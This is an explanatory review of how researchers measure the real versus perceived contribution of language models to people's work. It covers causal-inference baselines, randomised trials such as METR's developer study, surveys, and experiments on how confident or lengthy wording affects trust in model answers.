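# Apparent and Real Help from Language Models: How to Measure What a Model Contributes to Shared Work

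## What counts as real help from a language model?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text in reply to text. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people have come to use language models to draft reports, write software, look up facts and talk through plans. Much of this is shared work, in which a person sets the task, the model returns text, and the person keeps, changes or discards it. The finished product rarely shows who supplied what, so researchers measure the model's contribution by comparing work that people did with and without a model, asking experts to look for faults in the product, and tracing particular ideas or passages to their origin. The definitions behind these methods come mostly from statistics and medicine and are older than language models.

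### Two scores, one of them unseen

An analyst writes a report with a model's help, and a grader gives it 66 out of 100. To know whether the model helped, we also need the score she would have earned on the same report without it. The model's real contribution is the difference between the two scores. If she would have scored 60 alone, the model added 6 points, but if she would have scored 70, it lowered her score by 4.

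Only one of these scores exists, because she wrote the report with the model. Even if she tries again later without it, she won't produce the report she would have written that week. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He defined the effect of a treatment on a "unit" (a person, a household, a plot of land) as the outcome under the treatment minus the outcome under an alternative, and noted that nobody can observe both on the same unit. One of his examples is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. The test in June can't show how the same child would have done under the old programme.

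Each way around the problem requires an assumption. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the lamp come on feels sure it would have stayed off otherwise, because lamps in that room don't light up by themselves. This reasoning assumes that the untreated outcome stays the same from one moment to the next, and that the untreated trial doesn't affect the treated one. Both assumptions usually hold for lamps but mostly fail for people. For example, an analyst who writes a report alone and then writes it again with a model has had practice by the second attempt.

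In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), each physician answered 16 questions. For each question, they chose an answer unaided, then saw a model's answer and chose a final one. This design is useful because it records what each physician thought before the model had any influence. But the physicians also got a second look at each question, which might have helped even without a model. The researchers accept that the change in accuracy sets a bound on the benefit of their system but does not separate it from the benefit of decision support in general.

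Holland's other way around gives up on the individual and compares averages across groups. Most of the evidence on language models takes this form.

### Baselines and uplift

Holland also insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. "Without the model" can describe different situations. The analyst might have had only her own notes, or she might have had a search engine and scored 64. For the same report and model, the model's contribution is 6 points compared with her notes alone and 2 points compared with the search engine. The baseline is the situation used for comparison, and a claim that omits it does not specify how much the model helped.

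In practice, baselines vary widely. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running experiments of this kind, and heard of comparison groups that ranged from people with basic internet search to people with access to human experts. One interviewee, discussing studies of the AI programming tool Copilot, noted that programmers already had autocomplete before it. A study that gives its comparison group a bare text editor will count some of the benefit of autocomplete as Copilot's.

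A baseline can also be so high that there is little help to measure. In the work for *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers without any AI system completed a test protocol mostly successfully, so no model could have added much, however good its advice.

Some writers use "baseline" more loosely, to mean a measurement of the same people before they got the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that such a measurement cannot replace a comparison group. If a team's reports improve in the six months after it gets a model, some of the improvement may come from six months of practice.

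Uplift is the measured gain in speed, quality or value from having the model, relative to a stated baseline. Paskov and colleagues keep the word as the accepted label but call it a misnomer, since it implies an improvement and some studies find none. *Principles and Guidelines* prefers "treatment effect", which can be positive, zero or negative. It also lists how organisations have used "uplift", and the uses differ so much that two documents can both report it and have measured unrelated things. For RAND, a research institute, it covers any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute tied it to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant the change from one version of a model to the next, which doesn't involve human performance.

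### What the person believes

The analyst correctly judges the report to be worth about 66 and thinks she would have scored 46 on her own, so she believes the model gave her 20 points. Those 20 points are apparent help, which is how much a person believes the model improved their work or saved them time. She would actually have scored 60 without the model, so its real contribution is 6 points. She overestimates it by 14 points entirely because she underestimates how well she would have done alone.

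She could have gone wrong about the finished report as well, so it helps to keep the two possible errors apart:

overestimate = (believed score with the model − actual score with it) − (believed score alone − actual score alone)

Here that is (66 − 66) − (46 − 60) = 14.

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison for time and effort on small tasks, such as arithmetic or naming Olympic medallists, and found both kinds of error. People predicted that a chatbot would save them an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds, a difference too small to tell reliably from zero. Their predictions for working alone were about right (99 seconds predicted, 93.7 actual), but they expected the tasks to take 43.3 seconds with the chatbot, when they took 86.2. They judged the mental effort of working with AI accurately but overestimated the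 effort of working alone (2.66 predicted, 2.36 actual on a seven-point scale), which is a smaller version of the analyst's mistake. One group made the predictions and another did the tasks, so the gaps are between averages and show what people expected beforehand. An analyst who looks back at her own report may err by more or less.

She may also underestimate the model's help. If she believes she would have scored 66 anyway, apparent help is zero, even though the model contributed 6 points. A good suggestion often seems obvious once people have read it, and they can easily conclude that they were about to think of it themselves.

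### Correct, persuasive, useful, welcome

Calling an answer "helpful" conflates four things: that it is correct, that it is persuasive, that it improved the final result, and that the user felt helped. For example, the analyst might consult a model four times for a report on why fewer people are riding the buses in her town.

A woman writing a report asks a language model when the last fare rise took effect. The model gives the right date, and she believes it, but the date was already in her notes, so the report is the same as it would have been without the model.

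She asks the model what might explain the fall, and it answers, wrongly, that a secondary school closed. When she checks this, she opens the attendance figures, notices that the missing passengers are all on weekday mornings, and finds that the school has moved its starting time to an hour with no bus. The false answer led to the best page in the report, and by the definition above it is a real contribution, because she would not have looked without it. The definition does not settle how much of the credit the model deserves.

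Suppose a writer asks a model for national context for her report on a local decline. The model produces a fluent paragraph that attributes the decline to a countrywide trend, and she includes it because it reads well. The trend doesn't exist, so the paragraph makes the report worse, even though she remembers it as the point when the writing began to flow.

Finally she pastes in her table of passenger numbers. The model's reply includes several comments on the table's layout and, among them, a note that last year's total covers only eleven months. She corrects the total and thinks no more about it. Without the correction, the headline figure would have been wrong and the council would have rejected the report.

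| Answer | Correct? | Did it persuade her? | Effect on the report | Did she feel helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the fare rise | Yes | Yes | None | A little |
| The school that closed | No | No | Large improvement | No |
| The national trend | No | Yes | Harm | Very much |
| The eleven-month total | Yes | Once she had checked | Saved it | Hardly |

Researchers measure the correctness of answers, users' feelings and the quality of finished work in different ways, and they make mistakes when they substitute one measure for another. Benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, test whether a model's answers are correct. A high score does not imply that people who use the model will do better work, as *Principles and Guidelines* points out, because no people took part in the test. Ratings of answers reflect persuasiveness as well as correctness. Questionnaires record how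 users feel. To measure the effect on the work directly, researchers have to compare finished work with a baseline.

Early studies suggest that the measures are fairly far apart. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game, scored by a count of discs, with or without AI assistance. Players' sense of how well they had done correlated with the actual count at only 0.41, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation was about as weak among players with no AI (0.43), so AI assistance doesn't explain it; people are middling judges of their own performance to begin with. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), users worked with stronger and weaker models that were described to them in different ways. The descriptions accounted for under 1 percent of the variation in how well users performed, and the strength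 of the model for about 7 percent. Yet users' evaluations of the models followed their expectations more than the performance.

"The final result" also needs to be defined carefully. In the disc game, AI assistance raised players' scores while they had it but gave no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. Someone who wants a high score today and someone who wants to become a better player could therefore correctly draw opposite conclusions about whether it helped them. A score can also fail to measure what it is supposed to. If graders reward length and smooth prose, a model that supplies both will raise reports' marks even when their claims are no better supported.

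### How experiments estimate the missing score

Nobody can learn what this analyst would have scored alone, but a researcher can learn what analysts like her score alone on average by taking a large number of them and tossing a coin to decide whether each one gets the model. This is called random assignment, and an experiment that uses it is a randomised controlled trial. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model differ from people who don't. They may be keener, more junior, or on tighter deadlines, and any of these could affect the scores. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains in its glossary that random assignment allows researchers to attribute a difference in outcomes to the intervention rather than to existing differences.

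Suppose the model group averages 66 and the other group 60. The estimated effect is an average gain of 6 points, which could mean that everyone gained 6 or that one person in five gained 30 and the rest gained nothing. It is also the effect of offering the model rather than of using it, since some people in the model group will have ignored it. Luck in who landed in which group also affects the estimate, and a confidence interval expresses how much. With 100 analysts in each group, and individual scores that typically lie about 15 points from the average, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 10. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true average effect. With only 30 analysts per group, the interval runs from about −2 to 14, which is compatible with anything from slight harm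 to a large benefit.

*Principles and Guidelines* estimates that a study with 30 people per group has less than a 20 percent chance of detecting an effect of this size under the strict standard of proof it recommends for new claims. Under the customary standard, the chance is closer to a third. The team that ran the laboratory study, however, concluded that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for studies of uplift, and that researchers should describe how a model changes what people do. A small study can provide a useful description, but it can't distinguish an effect of 6 points from no effect.

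Blinding means keeping people from knowing who got the treatment, so that their expectations can't affect the outcome. Drug trials can use a dummy pill, but there is no dummy chatbot, and Paskov and colleagues report that blinding participants is often infeasible for that reason. Some of any measured effect may therefore come from participants' expectations of AI. Graders are easier to blind because the researcher can remove the names, shuffle the reports and give them to people who had no other part in the study, though a grader may still recognise a model's style.

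Experiments, like users, can overestimate or underestimate a model's help. Enthusiasm in the model group can inflate the measured effect, while people in the comparison group who secretly use a chatbot shrink it. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected such cheating to be much more common than in drug trials, where the comparison group can't easily get the drug.

A successful study supports a specific kind of claim, for which *Principles and Guidelines* offers a template. For the analysts, it might read: among junior analysts writing a two-hour report, access to this model raised scores from blinded graders by an average of 6 points (95 percent interval 2 to 10), compared with colleagues who had only their notes. This claim does not cover senior analysts or next year's model.

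People also judge answers earlier, when models are trained on human ratings. They see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will like, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well on that prediction. The raters choose before anyone has used the answer, so they cannot see what becomes of the report, and they can reward correctness only as far as they can check it. A rater without the passenger figures could easily prefer the paragraph about the national trend to the remark about the eleven months.

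## Can people tell how much a model has helped them?

Someone who has finished a piece of work with a model knows more about the model's help than a rater who only read its answers. They know roughly how long the work took and how many of the model's suggestions they threw away, but they can only guess how it would have gone without the model. Researchers can check these guesses against results from people or tasks that had no model. The few who have done so mostly found that people overestimate how much the model helped, sometimes by a wide margin.

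### Sixteen programmers

The best-known check is a trial with 16 programmers that Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They report it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers all contributed regularly to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had five years' experience with their project, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

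Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. If the toss had come first, developers might have chosen bigger tasks when they were allowed AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI system, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed, and logged their own time on each, including any fixes that a reviewer asked for.

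In a study by METR (2026), developers forecast that AI would cut their time on tasks by 24 percent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20 percent. But the tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use AI (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 39 percent longer). So for a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed they had needed about 80 minutes with it, but they had actually needed about 119.

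The 19 percent is not a simple ratio of averages, which would have given 34 percent. By chance, the AI-allowed tasks looked a little harder: the developers had forecast 116 minutes for them without AI, against 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this by fitting the equation

log(time taken) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. The last term absorbs the difficulty of the task, β is the difference that remains between the two conditions, and e^β − 1 converts it to a percentage change in time. The forecasts are safe to use for this because the developers made them before the coin toss.

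The developers logged their hours accurately enough, even though they badly misjudged their own speed. On a subset of tasks with screen recordings, the length of the recordings gave a slowdown of 25 percent, and the developers' logs gave 24 percent. Their mistake was in estimating how long the tasks would have taken without the model.

The slowdown and the misjudgement deserve different amounts of trust, though people often treat them as one finding. The slowdown occurred among developers who knew their code extremely well and were using the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues say that AI might greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. METR now thinks developers probably gain more from AI than they did then, though its later trial gave only very weak evidence of how much more. The misjudgement can occur even when AI saves time. Someone who saves 20 percent of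 her time but believes she saved 50 percent is making the same kind of error. The misjudgement is also more robust to sampling error. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, tasks took 2 percent longer, which is 22 points from the saving the developers believed in.

The estimate of 20 percent, however, comes from 16 people answering one question about all their tasks at once. Some of them had their exit interview as much as six weeks after finishing their last task. They might have judged better if asked after each task.

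The participants were far too optimistic about AI overall, but they had some sense of when it would help. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had predicted savings of a third or more, and the slowdown was worst where they had predicted the smallest savings. Outside experts did no better, even after reading a detailed description of the study: 34 economists predicted an average time saving of 39 percent, and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38 percent.

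### Sums and spelling mistakes

People can overestimate a chatbot's help even on short tasks, which leave less to keep track of than a two-hour programming job. Yu and colleagues ran three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants in total, using tasks that took under five minutes each. Participants predicted that a chatbot would save them about seven times as much time as it did. The 12 kinds of task each had an easier and a harder version, such as naming one Olympic medallist or five, or adding two numbers or seven.

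On the easier versions, people were slower with the chatbot, taking about 70 seconds with it and 60 without, because they had to write a prompt and deal with the reply. Across all the tasks, writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds, which was longer than people had predicted for the whole job, and dealing with the reply took another 37.6 seconds.

Participants expected human help to save them much less time than AI. They predicted a saving of about 11 seconds when Yu and colleagues asked them to imagine assistance from another, highly intelligent participant. Nobody measured how much time such a helper would have saved, so we can't tell whether that prediction was accurate.

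People also misjudged how often they would use the chatbot. One group, asked how they would prefer to do the tasks, chose AI for 33 percent of them, while another group that had a chatbot on the page used it for 47 percent. For five of the tasks, including adding 27 and 56, almost nobody said they would want AI, yet between 21 and 54 percent of people used it when it was there. Some of this may be curiosity, since a single prompt counted as use, and some participants only wanted to check an answer they already had. But anyone adding up a model's help over a month has to remember how often she used it, and these results give little reason to trust her count.

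Experience with AI may not correct this. In the third study, Yu and colleagues assigned people to do two tasks with AI, two tasks alone, or a personality questionnaire, and then let them choose whether to use AI on two more easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5 percent of the later tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had started alone. The people who had worked alone used AI about as often as those who had filled in the questionnaire, which suggests that using AI made people more likely to choose it again and that working alone didn't make them less likely to.

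Earlier use also affected participants' beliefs. After the easy tasks, people who had begun with AI agreed less with the statement that working alone was faster. The statement was true, so earlier use had made their judgement slightly less accurate, though participants in general still agreed with it. Yu and colleagues measured the carryover within a single session, so it could be inertia that wears off by the next day.

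### Guessing a test score

People can misjudge the quality of their work as well as the time it took. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had ChatGPT open beside the questions and had to send it at least one prompt per problem. They solved 13.0 problems on average and thought they had solved 16.5. In a second study, the researchers promised extra pay for accurate estimates, but this made no visible difference. People with ChatGPT scored 13.3 and guessed 17.1.

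The second study also had a group of 207 people who worked without AI. They scored 9.7 and guessed 13.6. Both this group and the ChatGPT users overestimated their scores by nearly 4 points, so the overestimate doesn't show that ChatGPT gave people an inflated view of themselves.

To find out whether people overestimate the model's help, we also need to know how they think they would have done alone. Fernandes and colleagues asked for this in their first study, and the average answer was 11.6. They had no unaided group of their own in that study, but they compared their participants with 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without AI for earlier researchers and averaged 9.5. The formula used earlier for the analyst's report then gives:

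(16.5 − 13.0) − (11.6 − 9.5) = 3.5 − 2.1 = 1.4

The participants credited ChatGPT with about 4.9 extra correct answers, when the measured difference was about 3.5. They therefore overestimated its help by about 1.4 answers, or 40 percent. This is much less than their error about their own scores would suggest, because they also overestimated how well they would have done without it, and the two errors partly cancelled. The 1.4 is a rough figure because the unaided people came from a different study, and people were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

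The participants were also poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence was 82 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones. Reliance on the chatbot may explain some of this, because someone who hasn't worked through a problem has little basis for judging the answer. In the first study, 145 of the 246 participants described relying heavily on the chatbot, typically pasting in the question and taking the answer. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an article about the research, also reports that most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question.

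People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was weak, at 0.21, but one might have expected people with more understanding to overestimate less.

Without AI, weak performers usually overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates a general tendency to guess high from ignorance of one's own skill. This ignorance was clear in the earlier, unaided sample but not among the ChatGPT users, who mostly guessed high. The researchers describe this as levelling, meaning that people using AI differed less in how well they judged themselves but as a group judged no better.

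People also sometimes guess too low. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) had 704 people in five conditions, one of them without AI, predict their scores on a short final test. Every group did better than it had predicted, by between half a question and one question on average. The groups with AI underestimated themselves slightly less than the group without it, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The direction of the error seems to depend on the task, so a researcher can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from everyone's estimate.

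### Why the guesses miss

People's estimates after the work may mostly be their expectations from before it, and this explanation has more evidence than the others. The law-test participants expected to solve 16.0 problems with ChatGPT and 11.6 without. After working for an average of 42 minutes, they estimated 16.5 and 11.6. The programmers' estimate went from 24 percent to 20 percent over weeks of work. None of these researchers changed people's expectations to see whether the estimates would follow. The closest test is the experiment in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, where expectations affected users' evaluations more than performance did.

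Work that takes less effort may also feel as if it takes less time. In Yu and colleagues' second study, which assigned people to use the chatbot or not, those who used it reported clearly less mental effort (1.74 against 2.36 on a seven-point scale) but saved hardly any time. One of the programmers said that AI made the work feel like less effort, while another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69 percent of the developers kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that all of them did so only because they misjudged their speed. A developer might reasonably accept working more slowly if the work was less tiring. But nobody has shown that lower effort causes people to misjudge time. Testing that would require an experiment that varied the effort of a task and held its length fixed.

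Another suggestion is that people don't count the time they spend waiting for the model. In recordings from the programming trial, when the developers could use AI, they spent about 4 percent of their time waiting for its output and 9 percent reviewing and cleaning it up. On the job that took 119 minutes and felt like 80, that would be roughly 5 minutes of waiting and 11 of reviewing and cleanup. Even if a developer forgot all of it, more than 20 minutes of the difference would remain unexplained. In the chatbot tasks, any uncounted time was probably spent writing prompts. But neither team asked participants to estimate the time for each activity separately, so we can't tell which minutes they forgot.

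People may also mistake visible output for progress. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it. A developer who watches a model fill a screen with code in seconds may feel that the job is nearly done when most of the checking is still ahead. In the trial, developers wrote 47 percent more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, but the difference was not statistically reliable, and longer code doesn't necessarily do more.

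Inexperience is the explanation with the least support. If people misjudged AI only because it was new to them, a little practice should help, but in the third study by Yu and colleagues it made their judgments slightly worse. Most of the programmers had already spent tens to hundreds of hours with language models. Years of use might still teach people to judge better, especially if they kept records of comparable jobs done without AI, but none of these studies lasted long enough to test this.

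### Asking 349 technical workers

Most claims about how much AI helps in offices and laboratories come from asking people. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, doctoral students and founders. The survey tried to be more careful than earlier ones by asking separately about speed and value. Speed meant how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value meant how much more the work was worth to the workers, their team or their managers. The distinction matters because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use it to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, even though the display adds little to her project.

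The median answer for speed was 3x. The median for value was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question. METR asked about value in three ways: how many months a worker would have needed without AI to produce last month's value, how many copies of her, working without AI, her team would have to hire to replace her, and what fraction of the value she would have produced without it. The questions about months and fractions should give matching answers. Someone who says she would have needed two months without AI should also say she would have produced half as much in one. The answers differed enough to surprise METR. Answers to the different questions tended to rise and fall together, so people weren't picking numbers at random. But if changing the wording can move the median from 1.4x to 2x, a single survey figure should have a wide margin of error.

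Survey respondents also recalled their past gains in value, and the median for March 2025 was 1.3x. The programmers in the trial held a very similar belief at about that time. They thought AI had cut their time by 20 percent, which is the same as working 1.25 times as fast, but their measured speed was about 0.84 times what it was without AI. The two groups had different jobs, and value isn't speed, so the trial doesn't prove the survey wrong. But it means that agreement between two sets of self-reports is weak evidence that either is accurate.

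METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any subgroup. They knew about the trial, which may have made them more realistic. It may also have made them too sceptical, or AI may be less suited to their work. METR weakly favours the first explanation but admits that it can offer little support for it. If knowing about the trial changed their answers, in either direction, the survey partly measures what people have read about AI.

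METR then looked closely at the seven people who had claimed a gain in value of 10x or more on at least two of the questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described achievements that didn't fit METR's sense of what AI agents could do. One seemed to have agents producing an impressive quantity of work, though METR suspected that they had increased the amount of output more than its value. The other two had given too little information to judge. METR therefore couldn't clearly confirm any of the seven claims, but its review was informal and the reviewers had reason to expect exaggeration. Seven extreme answers are also weak evidence about the other 342.

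The sample is a more general problem. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, while the rate was far higher among its staff and their acquaintances. People with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to reply. METR also tried to measure how much people valued the tools by asking how much of their salary they would give up to keep them for a month. The median answer was 29 percent, but answers varied enormously, no money changed hands, and METR had a language model estimate the salaries. METR regards the result as weak evidence.

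### What surveys are still good for

METR argues, reasonably, that surveys are still worth running alongside trials. Trials are expensive, and become more so as AI improves, because someone has to pay for the extra hours people spend working without it. A survey costs little, can cover many occupations at once, and is easy to run inside an AI company that would never take away its engineers' tools for a month.

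Surveys can also cover questions that a trial of fixed tasks has to leave out. When researchers choose the tasks before randomizing, they can't count a project that someone attempts only because she has AI. In a survey, they can ask her about that project, what she has stopped doing, how carefully she reviews the model's work, and what she expects next year. METR's respondents expected a gain of 2.5x by March 2027, and METR would like to ask the same people the same questions again so it can compare their forecasts with what they later report. That comparison wouldn't show whether the reports are true, but if people exaggerate by about the same amount each time, the change from one year to the next may be more informative than the gain reported in any single year.

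METR also recommends asking managers, or staff who study productivity, instead of the workers themselves. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, offers a good argument for this. It describes a 2025 survey in which most developers felt that AI had boosted them, alongside activity records showing that the time spent reviewing their proposed changes had risen steeply. A developer can be right that she writes code faster and not notice that her colleagues now spend longer checking it, but her manager might notice. However, the economists and machine-learning specialists who forecast the result of the programming trial were even further off than the programmers. They had only a description of the work, while a manager would have the work itself. That ought to help, but it is unknown whether it does. METR knows of only one study, by Becker and colleagues, that collected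 both survey answers and trial measurements from the same people, and it asked the developers.

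## How much do confidence, length and polish sway judgement when the content stays the same?

The analyst working on the falling bus numbers accepted a false paragraph about a national trend because it read well. She might have checked the claim if the model had stated it in one plain sentence or had started with "I am not sure". People make many small judgements like this before they estimate how much a model helped, and these judgements probably affect the estimate.

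A fluent answer may also be a better one, so a single case can't show what effect the polish had. To separate polish from quality, researchers write several versions of an answer that make the same claim but differ in one feature, such as tone or length. They assign the versions at random, then record how strongly people believe the answer, whether they act on it, and how often they end up right. A change in one of these measures doesn't always change the others. For example, a doubtful tone might make someone believe an answer less, but she may still act on it if she has no better one.

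Changing only the presentation of an explanation is hard, because a longer one usually contains more information and a doubtful one tends to give reasons for the doubt. Some of the experiments below held the content constant better than others.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answers were correct. Some participants judged GPT-3.5's or PaLM 2's answers to multiple-choice questions, and others judged GPT-4o mini's short answers to trivia questions. Each participant read 40 answers, usually with the model's explanation.

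Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which chatbot users don't normally see. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescaled them to add up to one, and used the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. For the trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "true".

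Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the answers that get a confidence of 70 percent are correct. To measure how far confidence departs from this, the researchers sorted the answers into bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence in the bin − share correct in the bin|

Suppose someone is 80 percent confident in each of 60 answers, half of which are right, and 40 percent confident in each of another 40, 45 percent of which are right. Her ECE is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence in them. Steyvers and colleagues measured it by comparing the ECE of people's confidence with the ECE of the model's.

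Good calibration isn't enough to make confidence useful. Someone who assigns 60 percent confidence to every answer from a model that is right 60 percent of the time has an ECE of zero, but she can't tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. The researchers measured this ability with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The discrimination gap is the difference between the model's AUC and people's.

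In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. For GPT-3.5, people's ECE was 0.264, compared with 0.104 for the model, mostly because people were too confident. Their AUC was 0.589, only a little better than guessing, while the model's was 0.751. So the model's internal probabilities contained information about which answers were wrong, but most of it was either missing from the explanations or not noticed by readers.

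The calibration gap was much smaller for GPT-4o mini (0.165 against 0.141), partly because that model was underconfident. The choice of questions also affected people's calibration. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which meant including many hard ones. GPT-4o mini was right on 85 percent of a larger sample of trivia questions but on only 63 percent of those that participants saw. People who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain the discrimination gap, since people who trust every answer equally have an AUC of 0.5 however much they trust the answers.

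### Longer explanations and doubtful wording

In the second experiment, another 179 people saw the model's answers in nine styles, which combined three levels of stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Answers without an explanation had about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

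People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. Steyvers and colleagues report Bayes factors of 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short explanations against none. A Bayes factor is how many times better the data fit a real difference than no difference, so a large factor is strong evidence that a difference exists but doesn't imply that the difference is large.

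Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The Bayes factor was 0.23, which means the data were about four times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. Participants who rated their knowledge of a topic more highly were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The wording also had a strong effect. People were less confident when the explanation was worded as "somewhat sure" than as "sure", and less confident again when it was worded as "not sure", with Bayes factors over 100 for each step. However, the content also changed somewhat. The researchers got the doubtful versions by asking the model to explain why it wasn't sure, so it produced arguments against its own answer. One sample explanation even ends by calling a different option correct, which gave readers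 good reason to doubt the model's answer whatever the tone.

Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They reanalysed the ratings from the second experiment, keeping only those where the wording happened to fit. For GPT-3.5, the fitting wording was "not sure" for a confidence up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75, and "sure" above that.

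| Model | ECE: model | ECE: people, default wording | ECE: people, matched wording | AUC: model | AUC: people, default wording | AUC: people, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Matched wording narrowed both gaps for all three models. The figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. When they averaged over all the cut-offs they had tried for GPT-3.5, the ECE was 0.203 and the AUC 0.649, still better than with the default wording. Results were similar in a further experiment where the model rewrote its default explanations in each tone.

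But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Participants gave the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those questions. They could better tell which answers were doubtful, but they didn't know enough to correct them. An expert, or someone with a search engine, might have corrected more of them.

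### A confident tone and planted errors

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) kept the content closer to fixed. They gave each of 800 people a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's step-by-step argument that the behaviour was or wasn't acceptable. Some arguments were sound, and the others contained a planted error: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail.

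The researchers varied the tone separately by swapping a few words. Hedged versions used words like "might" and "perhaps", neutral versions used "likely" and "suggests", and confident versions used "definitely" and "it is evident that". They checked that the swaps didn't alter features such as length. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

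| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Park and colleagues estimate that a confident tone cut the odds of people reporting an error by about 39 percent relative to a neutral tone, after adjusting for the type of error and differences between the situations. Tone had no reliable effect on agreement or trust, so a researcher who had only asked people how much they trusted the system would have missed the effect on error reporting.

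Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. That is probably right, but the percentages in the table seem to include the sound arguments, where reporting an error is a false alarm. They average about 46 percent, which falls between the rates at which people reported errors in flawed arguments (about 58 percent) and sound ones (15.5 percent). So part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms, because a confident tone may make people less willing to report errors whether or not there are any. Still, the effect was largest for arguments with a missing step, so at least some of the drop came from missed errors.

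The type of error mattered more than the tone. People flagged 69 percent of the arguments with contradictions and 66 percent of those with invented details, but only 39 percent of those with missing steps. Readers can see a contradiction on the page, but to notice a missing step they have to work out what should have been there. Some participants may also have thought the step too obvious to state. Missing steps were the most common fault the researchers found in arguments that six models had written without any planted errors.

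People who missed the error in a flawed argument rated it almost as highly as others rated the sound arguments. Their agreement averaged 4.08 and their trust 3.12, compared with 4.21 and 3.23 for the sound arguments. Among those who reported the error, agreement averaged 3.30 and trust 1.99. This comparison isn't randomised, so people who disliked the verdict may have looked harder for a mistake.

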